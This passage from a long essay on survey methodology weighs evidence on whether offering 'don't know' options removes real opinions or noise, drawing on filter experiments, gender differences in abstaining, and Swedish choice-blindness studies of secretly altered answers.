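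The researchers concluded that the non-voters would have voted against the plan if they had not been offered the option of not voting. Respondents' other answers support this. People who had no wish to visit Alaska, or who did not want the government to protect large areas of wilderness, were more likely to abstain, and they were also more likely to oppose the plan or might be expected to. A statistical test could not distinguish the non-voters from the opponents, but it included few people. The paper reports that 57 people took no side, but a later breakdown lists only 30.

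### How much the price test could show

If people have a real view of the plan, fewer of them should support it when it costs more. On both forms, support was lower when the cost was higher.

| Tax | Voted for, no option | Voted for, option offered |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 68% | 73% |
| $30 | 56% | 49% |
| $60 | 49% | 45% |
| $120 | 33% | 39% |

People who answer at random support a $120 plan as often as a $10 one, so if a "don't know" option removed them, votes should become more sensitive to price. Krosnick and colleagues found that offering the option did not have this effect, and counted this as further evidence that the extra votes cast without it were as good as the rest.

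The test was not sensitive enough to show this. Suppose that support among people with a view falls by 40 points as the price rises from $10 to $120, and that 12% of those answering an unfiltered question vote at random. Support on the unfiltered question would then fall by about 35 points, a difference of 5. With roughly 150 people at each price on each version of the question, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. The researchers would probably have found no difference even if everyone without a view had voted at random.

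Total support for the plan is a slightly better test. If the 11% who floated in the spoken interviews had been tossing coins, half of them would have voted for the plan, and support would have been about five points higher without the option. It was one point higher. With 622 people the margin of error is about eight points, so this result makes coin-tossing less likely but doesn't rule it out either. The simulation in the election survey also suggests that coin-tossing is less likely.

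Even if the floaters had no view, they may not have voted at random. Someone who can't decide about escort ships may well say "against", because it leaves things as they are and costs them nothing. In satisficing theory, a preference for the status quo is one of the shortcuts people take. A vote against the plan could then come from a person who had weighed it and thought it a poor use of $30, or from one who had stopped listening, and both would be counted as opponents.

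The panel had foreseen this difficulty and advised interviewers to ask people why they chose not to vote, then sort the replies. Some people might be indifferent between the two votes, which is a view of a kind. Others might need more time or information, want the decision made in some other way, or be bored and keen to finish. Only the bored are plainly satisficing, so counting the four groups would have given a clearer picture of what the option removes than the totals can.

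### Voting in secret

The remaining respondents in the oil-spill survey voted on a ballot that the interviewer did not see. The panel had worried that people would vote for a clean coast to please the interviewer, and a secret ballot was a way to check this.

The secret ballot also gave Krosnick and colleagues a way to test the two explanations of "don't know". They reported that more people chose the option when they voted in secret. On the satisficing account, this is because people have less reason to think when no interviewer is watching.

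The same result can support the other side. If people without a view answer because they are embarrassed to admit it, they should be more willing to say "would not vote" in secret. In Cincinnati, Bishop and his colleagues attributed opinions on invented issues largely to pressure from the interview. Secrecy removes both that pressure and the incentive to work hard.

Another possible explanation is that the option made a bigger difference in secret simply because it was harder to abstain there without it. A respondent speaking to an interviewer could say "I'm not sure" even when the option wasn't offered, but someone holding a ballot with two boxes had to spoil it or leave it blank. Subtracting the 622 spoken votes from the survey's totals leaves roughly 2% or 3% of secret voters who took no side without the option, and about 17% with it. The corresponding figures for spoken votes were 7%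 and 18%. People used the option about equally often in both settings, which differed mainly when it was missing.

### Who took the way out

In the third survey, the option raised the share of people without an opinion from 6% to 29%. Out of 1,000 interviews, a pollster using it would have had 710 opinions to analyse instead of 940, and the margin of error would have been about 15% larger.

The increase was largest among less educated people, on questions late in the interview, and among people who said they had put little effort into answering. Satisficing theory predicts all three, but most of these findings also fit the view that the option lets people who have no opinion say so.

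| The option had more effect | If it tempts people to satisfice | If it frees people without a view |
|---|---|---|
| Among the less educated | Working out an answer is harder for them | They have heard less about the issues |
| Among people who reported little effort | They were avoiding the work | They had nothing to think about |
| In secret voting | Nobody sees whether they try | Nobody sees that they have no view |
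| Late in the interview | They are tired | No obvious reason |

Education is particularly ambiguous because it reflects how much people know about public affairs as well as mental skill, which Krosnick and colleagues used it to measure. In the spoken half of the oil-spill survey, Carson and colleagues found no clear connection between schooling and abstaining after allowing for people's other characteristics, perhaps partly because the 20-minute briefing gave everyone the same information.

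The effect of a question's place in the interview is the best evidence for satisficing, because people get tired as an interview goes on but don't lose their opinions. This evidence is convincing as long as the later questions were not also about more obscure subjects. In the Dutch experiment, by contrast, refusals after a strong filter became less common as the questionnaire went on. Both results may be right, since a strong filter can alarm people at first and a plain "no opinion" can become more tempting as they tire.

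### Asking again without a way out

The most direct way to find out whether people who say "don't know" have a view is to ask them again. The Swedish political scientist Mikael Gilljam and the American sociologist Donald Granberg did this in *Should We Take Don't Know for an Answer?* (1993), using three questions from one survey about nuclear power, which Swedes had argued about for years. The first question included a "don't know" option, and 15% of people chose it. The two later questions left that option out, and only 3% and 4% failed to take a side.

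Most of the people who had said "don't know" therefore gave an opinion when they had no easy way to avoid answering. Gilljam and Granberg checked these opinions in two ways. The correlation between the two later answers was 0.82 among people who had answered the first question and 0.41 among those who had said "don't know". The later answers matched people's votes in Sweden's referendum on nuclear power 94% of the time in the first group and 76% of the time in the second.

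If some of the people who had said "don't know" held views as firm as everyone else's and the rest answered at random, the correlations would imply that about half of them had views. The votes would imply about 60%, assuming a guess matches a vote half the time. The results would look much the same, though, if nearly everyone in the group leaned faintly one way and nobody was guessing. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities, but in both, a filter removes some real information along with a good deal of noise.

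This result is more useful than a plain comparison of filtered and unfiltered answers because it shows the same people's answers with and without the option. It agrees with the Mannheim study of horror videos, where people who had first declined gave milder but not random opinions. It also goes against the stronger reading of Krosnick and colleagues. In Sweden, the answers a filter would have removed were clearly worse than the rest.

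Hidden opinions were unusually likely in Sweden in the years around its referendum, because every adult had been asked to vote on the subject and many who were unsure what to tell an interviewer had heard months of argument. The same 15% on a question about banking law might have held no views at all.

Factual questions can also test whether "don't know" tempts people to skip mental work. If it does, some people who choose it should know the answer to a question such as which party controls the Senate. The political scientists Luskin and Bullock found no such hidden knowledge among people questioned in live interviews. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, repeated the experiment and got the same result on two online survey platforms, but not on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

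This weakens the general claim that people say "don't know" when they have an answer, at least for questions of fact. It is weaker evidence about opinions, because people can take a minute to form a view on something they have never considered, such as escort ships for tankers, but can't work out which party controls the Senate by thinking harder. A "don't know" option could therefore hide very little knowledge and still discourage many people from forming an opinion.

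### Obscure questions

The 2002 paper changed many survey researchers' views of "don't know" options. Its conclusion that offering the option mainly invites satisficing was the usual view until a 2024 reassessment, based on an online survey, reopened the debate. How much pollsters should rely on the 2002 conclusion depends on the topic of the question.

The experiments provide little support for dropping the filter on obscure issues. In the oil-spill survey, interviewers spent 20 minutes explaining the plan before asking for a vote. Many respondents had probably never thought about escort ships, but by the time they voted they knew what the ships would do and cost. Carson and colleagues found that people who named the Exxon Valdez unprompted as a major accident were not clearly less likely to abstain than the others, which suggests that the briefing had closed much of the knowledge gap. Respondents'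 votes reflected preferences they had formed during the interview, and quite possibly good ones. Someone who hears the title of a banking bill and has three seconds to respond has had no such briefing.

The two tests of quality would also miss many of the empty answers that obscure questions attract. People who guess from a title what a bill is about will probably guess the same way next year, so their answers will look stable. A price test would miss these answers too. Support for the invented Harbour Records Act would surely be lower among people told it would cost each household $120 than among people told $10, because people know what $120 is worth to them without knowing anything about harbour records.

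The two tests were designed to detect random answers, and they do so reasonably well when there are enough of them. But a guess that a person makes consistently and for reasons passes both tests. This hardly matters on a familiar issue, where the guess is usually right, but it is the main problem on an obscure one. So the finding that filtered answers are no more stable than unfiltered ones can't be extended from defence spending to the Monetary Control Act.

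Nobody has a real opinion about an invented law such as the Public Affairs Act, so a filter can't discourage one. Satisficing may well explain why some people took a side on the Act, since agreeing to repeal a law takes no more effort than saying "don't know".

Most real bills fall somewhere in between. Perhaps one adult in ten has a view of a given bill on fishing quotas, another three would form a sensible one if somebody explained it, and the rest would not care. A filter would remove nearly all of those who don't care and many of those who would form a view. Whether that is a loss depends on what the pollster wants to know. If the pollster wants to report what the public thinks of the bill now, people who would need an explanation don't belong in the result, because they have no view yet. If the pollster wants to learn what people would think after hearing the arguments, as in the oil-spill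 survey, a filter at the start would turn away the people whose views the survey was meant to bring out. In that case it makes more sense to explain the bill first and offer a "don't know" option, if any, on the final question.

A pollster who doesn't have time for a 20-minute explanation can ask for the opinion without a filter, then ask how much the person had heard about the bill before the interview. Because this second question comes after the answer, it can't discourage anyone from giving one. Some people will exaggerate, as those in Britain who claimed to follow politics closely did, but the analyst can at least compare the answers of people who say they had heard of the bill with those of people who say they hadn't.

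## A "don't know" option in an online survey of 4,810 Americans

Krosnick and his colleagues based their advice against filters on in-person and telephone interviews from around 1990. Most polls have since moved online, where respondents can't tell an interviewer "I'm not sure". Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) retested the advice online in the autumn of 2022 in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*.

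The researchers recruited 4,810 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the population on age, gender and ethnicity. Respondents said whether they supported or opposed each of eight real policies, on abortion, border security, capital gains tax, the estate tax, infrastructure, the minimum wage, transgender people in the armed forces and vaccine mandates. A random half also saw "don't know" below the two answers, a format called a quasi-filter. The researchers told everyone at the start that they could skip any question. After each answer people rated how sure they were, and at the end they took a five-question quiz on politics.

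An online question without a "don't know" option comes close to forcing an answer, because hardly anyone skips it. In the half of the survey without the option, people skipped a question 10 times in 19,240. In the other half, they declined to take a side 2,868 times in 19,240, or 15%. Van de Maat had found much the same in 2012 among 5,728 members of a Dutch panel recruited by random sampling, so the result was not peculiar to Prolific. In that panel, 14% of answers were "don't know" when the option appeared in the list, and 16% when the question mentioned it as well. When people could only skip, they left 1% of questions unanswered.

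The American survey repeated three of its questions near the end with the formats swapped, so someone who had said "don't know" about the estate tax now had to choose between keeping it and eliminating it. One respondent who still had no idea wrote to complain, and asked the researchers to treat the second answer as "forced and therefore invalid".

### Fewer supporters, much the same balance

The option made the most difference on the two tax questions. On the estate tax, a federal tax on large inheritances, 38.5% of respondents chose "don't know", as did 20% on a cut in capital gains tax. On the other six issues, about 6% to 13% did.

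When respondents were offered a "don't know" option, average support for the eight policies fell from 67.3% of all respondents to 58.8%, and three of the policies (the two taxes and vaccine mandates) no longer had a majority. Most people in the half of the sample without the option wanted to repeal the estate tax, but "don't know" was the most common answer in the half that had it.

Among people who took a side, though, the more popular side's share was only about one percentage point higher with the option than without it on the same issue, a difference that could easily be chance.

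We should expect a small shift even if many floaters were guessing. If 68% of people with a view support a policy, and the 15% of the sample with no view toss a coin, support in the whole sample will be 65.3%. Removing the coin-tossers raises it by less than three points, because they are a small part of the sample and half of them picked the popular side anyway.

The shift Elkjær and Wlezien observed was a little over a third of that. By similar reasoning, they estimated that 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" answered at random when that option was missing, and that the rest had a preference. This is more than the one in five suggested by the election survey that Krosnick and his colleagues analysed, but given the uncertainty about the one-point shift, the true share could be anything from none to about four in five.

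The estimate also assumes that everyone who wasn't answering at random already had a preference, and that these people divided as the rest of the sample did. Someone who guessed that an infrastructure bill would repair roads, and favoured that, would count as already having a preference. On capital gains tax, the balance of answers moved towards an even split when the survey offered "don't know". No number of people answering at random could produce that shift, though it was small enough to be chance.

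### People who knew little about politics

About 18% of the sample got no more than one of the five quiz questions right. This group chose "don't know" 22.5% of the time, versus 10.7% for people who got four or five right. The gap was much wider on the estate tax, 56% compared with 28%.

If these people guess when they have to answer, their answers should split almost evenly without a "don't know" option and less evenly with one. The table shows how much further from an even split this group's balance of opinion was with the option, and how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

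| Issue | Shift away from an even split (points) | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | 10 | 1.9% |
| Abortion | 7.2 | 1.2% |
| Infrastructure | 5.6 | 2.3% |
| Transgender people in the armed forces | 5.0 | 9.6% |
| Minimum wage | 3.0 | 21% |
| Capital gains tax, border security, vaccine mandates | No shift in this direction | |

On the estate tax, the least informed divided almost evenly when they had to take a side. When they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who still answered wanted to keep the tax. People who did well on the quiz gave nearly the same answers on these first five issues with or without a "don't know" option. Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that, among people who would have said "don't know" if they could, 73% of the least informed and 4% of the best informed were guessing.

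A ten-point shift in one group barely changed the national figure. The group was small, and more than half of its members chose "don't know". The group favored repeal more than well-informed respondents did, so losing those members lowered overall support for repeal, while the stronger support among those who still gave an opinion raised it.

These results call for caution because the researchers made many comparisons. Eight issues and three levels of knowledge give 24, before counting the further analyses by education, income, gender and voting. About one of these 24 would pass the usual one-in-twenty test by chance. Correcting for the eight tests on the least informed people would lower the threshold for each to about one in 160, and none of the three strongest results meets it. But if the eight tests were independent, three results this strong, all in the direction the researchers predicted,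 would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand surveys. The tests aren't quite independent, since the same people answered all eight questions. It seems fairly safe to believe that the option changes the apparent views of people who know little about politics, but it is much less clear on which issues.

This fits poorly with the explanation Elkjær and Wlezien prefer, that the option matters mainly on issues that get little public attention. Abortion is one of the most prominent American issues, and 98% of people felt fairly or extremely sure of their answer on it, yet it shows the second-largest shift in the table. Capital gains tax, which drew the second-most "don't knows", shows no shift. The wording of the abortion question might explain its result. It asked about *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had made abortion a constitutional right and that the Supreme Court had overturned three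 months before the survey began, and people can have firm views on abortion without knowing what that case decided.

The researchers also allowed that people without an opinion might rely on a rule of thumb and so lean one way. This is sensible and agrees with earlier experiments on imputed meaning. But it makes the theory hard to refute, because a shift away from an even split counts as evidence of guessing, no shift fits satisficing, and a shift the other way fits rules of thumb.

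Some researchers care more about the gaps between groups than about the totals. On infrastructure and abortion, which group was more supportive, the better-informed or the less-informed, depended on whether the question offered "don't know". Studies of whether governments respond more to the rich than to the poor compare groups that differ in how much they know, and rely largely on questions that didn't offer "don't know". Elkjær and Wlezien suspect that such studies exaggerate how unequally governments respond.

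### Were the remaining answers better?

People who were offered a "don't know" option but took a side were surer of their answers than people who weren't offered one. The difference was small on the minimum wage and large on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien saw this as evidence against satisficing theory, which in their view gives no reason why people who say "don't know" to save effort would be less sure than others.

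But average confidence can rise without anybody becoming surer, if the least sure people choose "don't know" and are left out of the average. On a scale from 1 ("not sure at all") to 4 ("extremely sure"), confidence on the estate tax averaged 3.0 without the option and 3.39 with it. If the 38.5% who would have chosen "don't know" had averaged about 2.4, between "not very sure" and "fairly sure", leaving them out would explain the whole increase.

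Satisficing theory can also explain why unsure people are the first to choose "don't know", since a question is harder for someone who is torn or has only a vague idea. So the rise in confidence doesn't show whether the people who chose "don't know" had no view or had one that would have taken some work to express. Saying that one is sure is also weak evidence of having a view. About 79% of people called themselves fairly or extremely sure about the estate tax, so some of the potential "don't knows" must have been among them.

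The share of people who say "don't know" is at least a useful warning about how unsure the other respondents may be. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, examined 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the percentage who said "don't know" explained about half the variation in the average confidence of those who gave an answer. An online poll that omits the option loses that information unless it asks people directly how sure they are.

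### Opinions that people keep to themselves

Some people who say "don't know" may have a view that they would rather not tell an interviewer. Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, looked for such people in the 1992 National Election Study, which asked whether the federal government should make sure that black and white pupils were taught together. Interviewers first asked whether respondents had been "concerned enough" to favour one side, and 35.3% did not get past this full filter.

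Among those who went on, 49.4% supported government action. Berinsky thought that some opponents had abstained for fear of sounding racist, whether or not racism was their reason for opposing it, and used a statistical model to estimate how many. The model uses people's age, schooling, politics and other characteristics to predict whether they answer and which side they take. It then estimates the correlation between the unexplained parts of these two decisions. If there is none, abstainers should divide much as other people with the same characteristics do. Berinsky found a strong correlation, about 0.75, meaning that people who were more willing to answer than their background suggested were also more favourable to integration. After adjusting for this, the model put support in the whole sample at 35.9%.

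Taken literally, those figures imply that only about one abstainer in nine supported government action, a strong inference about people who gave no answer. Berinsky therefore tested the method on an election whose result was known, the 1989 race for mayor of New York between David Dinkins, who was black, and Rudolph Giuliani, who was white. A poll that finished the day before the election gave Dinkins 56.4% of the support for the two men, with 14% of voters undecided. The corrected model gave him 51.8%, and he won 51.2%.

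This is a good result for the method, but it comes from only one election. Some undecided voters may have decided on Giuliani at the end, without having hidden anything. The same doubt applies to the schools question, where there is no vote to check against. The model can't distinguish a concealed opinion from one that hasn't been formed, because a person who truthfully says he hasn't been concerned enough to take a side may still be the kind of person who would have opposed integration if pressed.

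In *Silent Voices* (2004), Berinsky later called the resulting distortion "exclusion bias". Where it exists, pollsters have reason not to offer "don't know" on sensitive subjects, or at least to take account of the people who choose it. Online respondents have less reason to hide their views because no interviewer hears them. In the 2022 survey, offering "don't know" shifted the balance of opinion on transgender people in the armed forces by less than a point, though a single issue is weak evidence.

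Other people may hold back because they don't think their opinion counts. *The willingness to state an opinion* reports that people on lower incomes are more likely to answer political questions with "don't know", and links this to whether they feel entitled to a political opinion. A low income doesn't make a person's view of the minimum wage less real, but a pollster who drops the "don't knows" will record fewer views from people on low incomes.

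### Why women say "don't know" more often

The best-documented difference is between women and men. In two American surveys on foreign affairs in 2015, women chose "don't know" 41% of the time and men 27%, according to *Gender and Political Expression among International Relations Scholars and the Public* (2025). People with more schooling chose it less, but women with a college degree still chose it more often than men who had stopped at high school (36% against 30%). Among academics who study international relations, whom the same project also surveyed, the gap was only 2.6 points, but it remained even when the question concerned a scholar's own region or field.

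The researchers concluded that knowledge explains much of the gap and confidence explains some of the rest. Female scholars also reported being less sure of their answers than their male colleagues and chose extreme answers less often. The comparison with scholars probably overstates the role of knowledge a little, since women who are reluctant to give opinions on foreign policy are unlikely to become scholars of it.

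The pattern is just as persistent in Britain. In The House's *The Professor Will See You Now*, the political scientist Philip Cowley describes an analysis of more than 2,000 questions that the British Election Study put to almost 120,000 people over ten years. Women said "don't know" about twice as often as men in all 29 rounds, whatever the topic or format. Women are nearly as likely as men to vote, so a poll that drops these answers loses people who will vote. *What (wo)men don't know, and men guess?*, by Fowler, Bunting and colleagues, adds two experiments to work on the same 29 rounds to examine why the gap arises.

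Cowley also recalls a political quiz in which every answer offered was false. Most people chose "don't know", but men were more likely than women to pick one of the false answers. The quiz is the factual counterpart of a question about an invented law, and it suggests that part of the gap comes from men who answer without knowing. But some women do choose "don't know" when they know the answer. Luskin and Bullock found that "don't know" rarely conceals a right answer, but one of them later noted that it sometimes did for women and did not for men.

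The subject of the question also makes a difference. *What women "don't know"*, by a pollster for the American magazine The Argument, examines 98 questions from the magazine's recent online surveys that offered a "don't know" option. Women chose it more often than men on 90 of them, by less than five points on average. Of the eight exceptions, two were about voting and the president's approval, and six had some connection with raising children, such as vaccines and the age at which a child should first use social media. If temperament alone explained women's uncertainty, they should have chosen "don't know" more often on those questions too.

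The magazine worried that the gap might have turned a Democratic lead on education into a Republican one. In its December survey Republicans led by 36% to 35%, and 11% of women were unsure compared with 7% of men. But the extra four points of women amount to only about two points of the sample. To erase the Republican lead, they would have had to favor the Democrats by about three to one, a far more lopsided split than among women as a whole. The gap makes it harder to describe women's opinions, but it seldom changes which party is ahead.

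### The same option in other countries

Pew Research Center tested the option in questions about people and things that many respondents barely knew. It asked online panels in the United States and Australia how much confidence they had in various world leaders, and let a random half answer "Never heard of this person". Without that option, 34% of American respondents had some confidence in Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, and 42% had not too much. With it, those figures were 14 and 17 percentage points lower. The shares with a lot of confidence or none at all were nearly the same.

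So people who had never heard of Modi had mostly chosen the mild answers. Pew found the same pattern when it asked Australians to compare China with other wealthy countries and gave half of them a "not sure" option. In that half, 33% rated Chinese universities as average, compared with 47% of those without the option. Elkjær and Wlezien could not have seen this, because their respondents could choose only "support" or "oppose". When a question has graded answers, people without a view can choose a mild one, and a pollster may report them as moderates.

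It is also harder to argue that Pew's option invited people to satisfice. Some may have claimed ignorance to save effort, but anyone who really hadn't heard of Modi had no level of confidence in him to report. Many of the opinions behind the 31 points were therefore closer to opinions on an invented politician than to ones on the minimum wage.

Pew was mainly concerned with whether the option would upset comparisons between countries, and it mostly did not. The main exception was American confidence in Olaf Scholz, then the German chancellor, which differed by 11 points between the two forms of the question. Confidence in Scholz ran from 16% in Argentina to 76% in the Netherlands across the other countries surveyed, so America still ranked fairly low. An 11-point error is harmless in such a ranking, but it would be serious in a report on American opinion alone.

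The broadest experiment so far, Ghassim's *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses*, covered more than 32,000 people in ten countries in 2021. Offering an explicit "don't know" option produced more "don't knows" on questions that required more thought, and the most on questions of fact. On factual questions, the option lowered the share of all respondents who were right but raised the share who were right among those who gave an answer.

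An invented example shows how both can happen. Of 100 people facing four possible answers, 40 know the right one and 60 guess, so about 15 guessers are right by luck and 55 people are right in total. If 40 of the guessers say "don't know" instead, only about 45 people are right, but they make up 75% of the 60 who answer. Ghassim took the results as a sign that the option discourages guessing and cheating (people online can look things up). He concluded that it also leads to some satisficing but becomes more worthwhile as questions get harder. The test had right answers, so it can't show how far the same holds for opinions, but the increase in "don't knows" on harder questions is consistent with the American results on tax.

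### What pollsters do now

Pollsters differ on whether to offer a "don't know" option. The General Social Survey, a long-running American academic survey, leaves it off opinion questions when people fill in the questionnaire themselves, but lets them skip questions, which the 2022 experiment suggests very few will do. The New York Times, which polls mostly by telephone, doesn't read the option out but records it when someone volunteers it. Pew said after its experiment that it was inclined to offer the option in its online international surveys. The Argument offers it on many questions and, where it can, asks undecided respondents again without it. It always does this when asking how people would vote for Congress.

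The Argument has also tried replacing "don't know" with "neither agree nor disagree", which men and women chose at nearly the same rate. The gap between men and women may still be there, though. British researchers found that most people who say "neither" have no opinion, so the new format may only be counting them as neutral.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the polls are conducted. An interviewer can accept an "I don't know" without offering it, but an online survey has to either show the option or go without it. Another part comes from the precision lost when people don't give an opinion. Losing 15% of the answers makes the margin of error about 8% wider, and losing 38.5%, as on the estate tax, makes it about 28% wider. Pollsters also have different aims. An election pollster wants to know which way undecided people lean, because many of them will vote, while someone reporting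 on support for a tax bill needs to know how many people have no view of it.

Elkjær and Wlezien recommend leaving the option out on prominent issues, where it mostly reduces the number of answers, and considering it on obscure ones. In *Some Reflections on "Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls"* (2011), the pollster Sid Groeneman had similarly proposed leaving it out only if nearly everyone can be expected to have a view already, and including it when in doubt. Both rules rely on the pollster's judgement of what the public has thought about, and that judgement can be wrong. In 2022 most pollsters would probably have offered "don't know" on the estate tax and seen no need for it on *Roe v. Wade*.

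## Swedish experiments with secretly changed answers: when a stated answer becomes an opinion

Someone who answers a question, with or without a view behind the answer, may say something unrelated the next time, as many people in Converse's panel did. They may instead repeat the answer, which makes it look like an opinion, though they may simply remember what they said. Or the answer may change what they do, such as how they vote or what they buy. An answer that changes behaviour has become an opinion, even if the person had no view when they gave it.

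The ideal test would give people an answer they had never held and track what happened to it. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden did this with a conjuring trick. In their first experiment, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then showed them the other photograph as if it were their choice. They objected in only 13% of cases. In most of the others, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. The Lund group calls this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

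### A clipboard with two sets of statements

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the trick to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Half rated general principles, and the others rated current controversies, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight terrorism.

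The survey covered two pages on a clipboard. On the first page, the experimenters had lightly glued a slip of paper containing the statements over a second set with the opposite meaning. When people folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there. When they turned back to the first page, the slip stayed behind, so their ratings now stood beside the reversed statements. Someone who had given a 9 to forbidding surveillance appeared to have given a 9 to permitting it.

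The experimenter then asked people to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter summed up each answer ("so you do agree that...?") before the person explained it.

People noticed about 41% of the reversals on the spot, or just under half counting those they later claimed to have noticed. About 69% of people missed at least one of their two reversals. Those who did notice assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected a trick. The average reversal moved a person's answer 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so the missed answers were not lukewarm. Even when people had marked one of the two extremes, they missed 31% of the reversals.

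Three raters who did not know the original answers then judged which side each person had argued for. Based on their unanimous judgments, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

### A week later

Hall and his colleagues revealed the trick at the end of the interview, so they could not tell whether the new positions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before revealing it. They ran the experiment twice on the Lund campus, with 140 and then 232 people, aged about 23 on average.

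This time people used a tablet to mark their agreement with 12 political statements on a line from 0 to 100. One statement was that the state should take over running schools from local councils. The program then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite half of the line. Everyone read each of the four statements aloud and said where they stood on it, and a random half also had to explain why. A "change" button let them correct any answer. Minutes later they filled in a paper questionnaire that included the same four statements, and about a week later they filled in another.

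In both experiments people corrected about half of the altered answers. The table gives the average shift from the original answer towards the false one, in points on the 100-point line, for the two experiments combined.

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the false answer | 3 to 4 | about 2 |
| Accepted it and only read it out | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted it and gave reasons | 30 | 20 |

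A week later, 41% to 47% of the changed answers that participants had accepted were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original, while only 12% to 17% of the answers the program had not changed had moved to the other side.

These figures exaggerate the effect of the trick because they compare people who noticed an alteration with people who did not. Those who missed one had already been less sure of their answer, and unsure answers probably move more anyway. The program chose at random which answers to alter, so it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, noticed or not, with all the untouched ones. By that comparison, the shift was 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and between 5 and 7 points after a week.

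The effect of giving reasons shrinks in the same way. People who had to explain an altered answer were more likely to catch it (about 55% did, against 45% of those who only read it out), so those who still accepted it were a more select group, and probably a less certain one. Across all altered answers, people who gave reasons moved only about three points further towards the false answer in each experiment, which could be chance. Defending a false answer probably entrenches it in some people and helps others see that it is false. Among those who accepted the altered answer, how long they talked made no difference.

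### Did these people have opinions to begin with?

People who can argue for the opposite of what they said a few minutes earlier may seem to have had no view at all. Hall and colleagues considered using secretly changed answers as a decisive test of whether people hold real attitudes. They rejected the idea because it would mean that half of Sweden had no articulated attitude to the most prominent moral disputes of the day. That conclusion is uncomfortable but could still be true, and Converse had said much the same of Americans.

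The later experiments provide better evidence that people had views before their answers were changed. More than four in five of the unaltered answers were on the same side a week later, which would not have happened if people had answered at random, unless they remembered their earlier answers. People who noticed an alteration had also been surer of their original answer, at 70 to 77 on a 100-point scale, compared with 56 to 58 for those who missed it. Missing an alteration therefore seems to indicate a weaker view rather than no view. When answers were unaltered, people who explained their position held it no more strongly afterwards than people who only read it out.

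### People who notice and say nothing

"Blindness" may be the wrong word for some of these cases, because people may notice a swap without reporting it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with photographs and measured people's pupils, which widen in surprise. The 41 people who judged colour photographs objected to 56% of the swaps. When they were shown all the pairs afterwards, they picked out 83% of the swaps they had not objected to, and they seldom picked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils had also widened at the unreported swaps. Some said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others said they thought the swap was part of the experiment. A second group of 23 people, who judged black-and-white faces, could later identify only 29% of the swaps they had not objected to.

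This is the most serious challenge to the Lund group's interpretation, but it doesn't invalidate the results on political views. If people had knowingly played along with a false answer, we would expect them to go back to their own view on the paper questionnaire, where nobody asked them to defend anything. Instead, about 70% of the accepted answers were on the false side a few minutes later. Some who played along may have wanted to look consistent, or may have changed their minds when they saw the other answer, which Grassi and colleagues think is likely when people are unsure.

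How often people miss a swap also depends heavily on the task. In a recent version of the experiment, described in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people comparing pairs of unfamiliar AI-written replies missed 91% of the swaps.

### Memory or opinion

A shift that lasts a week might still be a memory of an answer rather than a view of the issue. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that at the second questionnaire people may have two conflicting memories of what they said, a faint one of the original answer and a fresh one of the false answer. The original answers were on average about 25 points from the middle of the line, and the false ones about 25 points on the other side. People who gave both memories equal weight would move halfway, or about 25 points, and those who accepted the false answer moved by 20 to 30.

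The Lund researchers don't regard this as a fault in reasoning, because they think people often learn their own attitudes as they learn other people's, by looking at what they have said and done, so that believing one has taken a position is a reason to hold it. A sceptic could reply that the participants were only trying to match their recorded answers. *The right face at the wrong place* lists several rival explanations for the same effect with faces, including memory, the need to be consistent and the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. The effect with faces may also be short-lived. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that people's preferences changed at first, but the change had gone a week later.

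Secretly changing people's answers avoids a problem in older research on whether choosing changes what people like. In a typical experiment, people rated some music albums, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated them all again. The chosen album's rating tended to rise and the rejected one's to fall. *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) discusses Chen and Risen's objection that this can happen when nobody's taste has changed. The first rating is only approximate, and the choice shows which album the person already liked better, so the second rating is likely to agree with the choice. In the Swedish experiments, people moved towards an answer they had originally rejected, so a settled preference can't explain the shift.

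Asking about something new is a better way to tell whether people hold an opinion or only remember their answer. People who have come to think that petrol taxes should fall have some reason to view the parties that would cut them more favourably, and they have no earlier answer about those parties to match.

### From altered answers to votes

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tested this during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. People marked how they meant to vote on a line from the left-wing bloc to the right-wing one, and rated 12 statements that divided the blocs. While 113 of them did so, the experimenter secretly filled in a matching sheet with answers that favoured the other side, then stuck it over theirs. These participants each explained about four altered answers, and corrected 22% of them. The experimenter then added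 up the sheet with them to show which bloc it favoured, and asked again how they would vote. Their voting intention had moved 16 points out of 100 towards the false total, compared with less than two points for the 47 people whose answers were not altered.

The researchers concluded that up to 48% of the voters were open to changing sides, compared with at most 10% in polls. But the 48% included about 18% who had been undecided from the start. During the one conversation, another 19% went from supporting a bloc to being undecided and 10% changed blocs, which is still a lot of movement.

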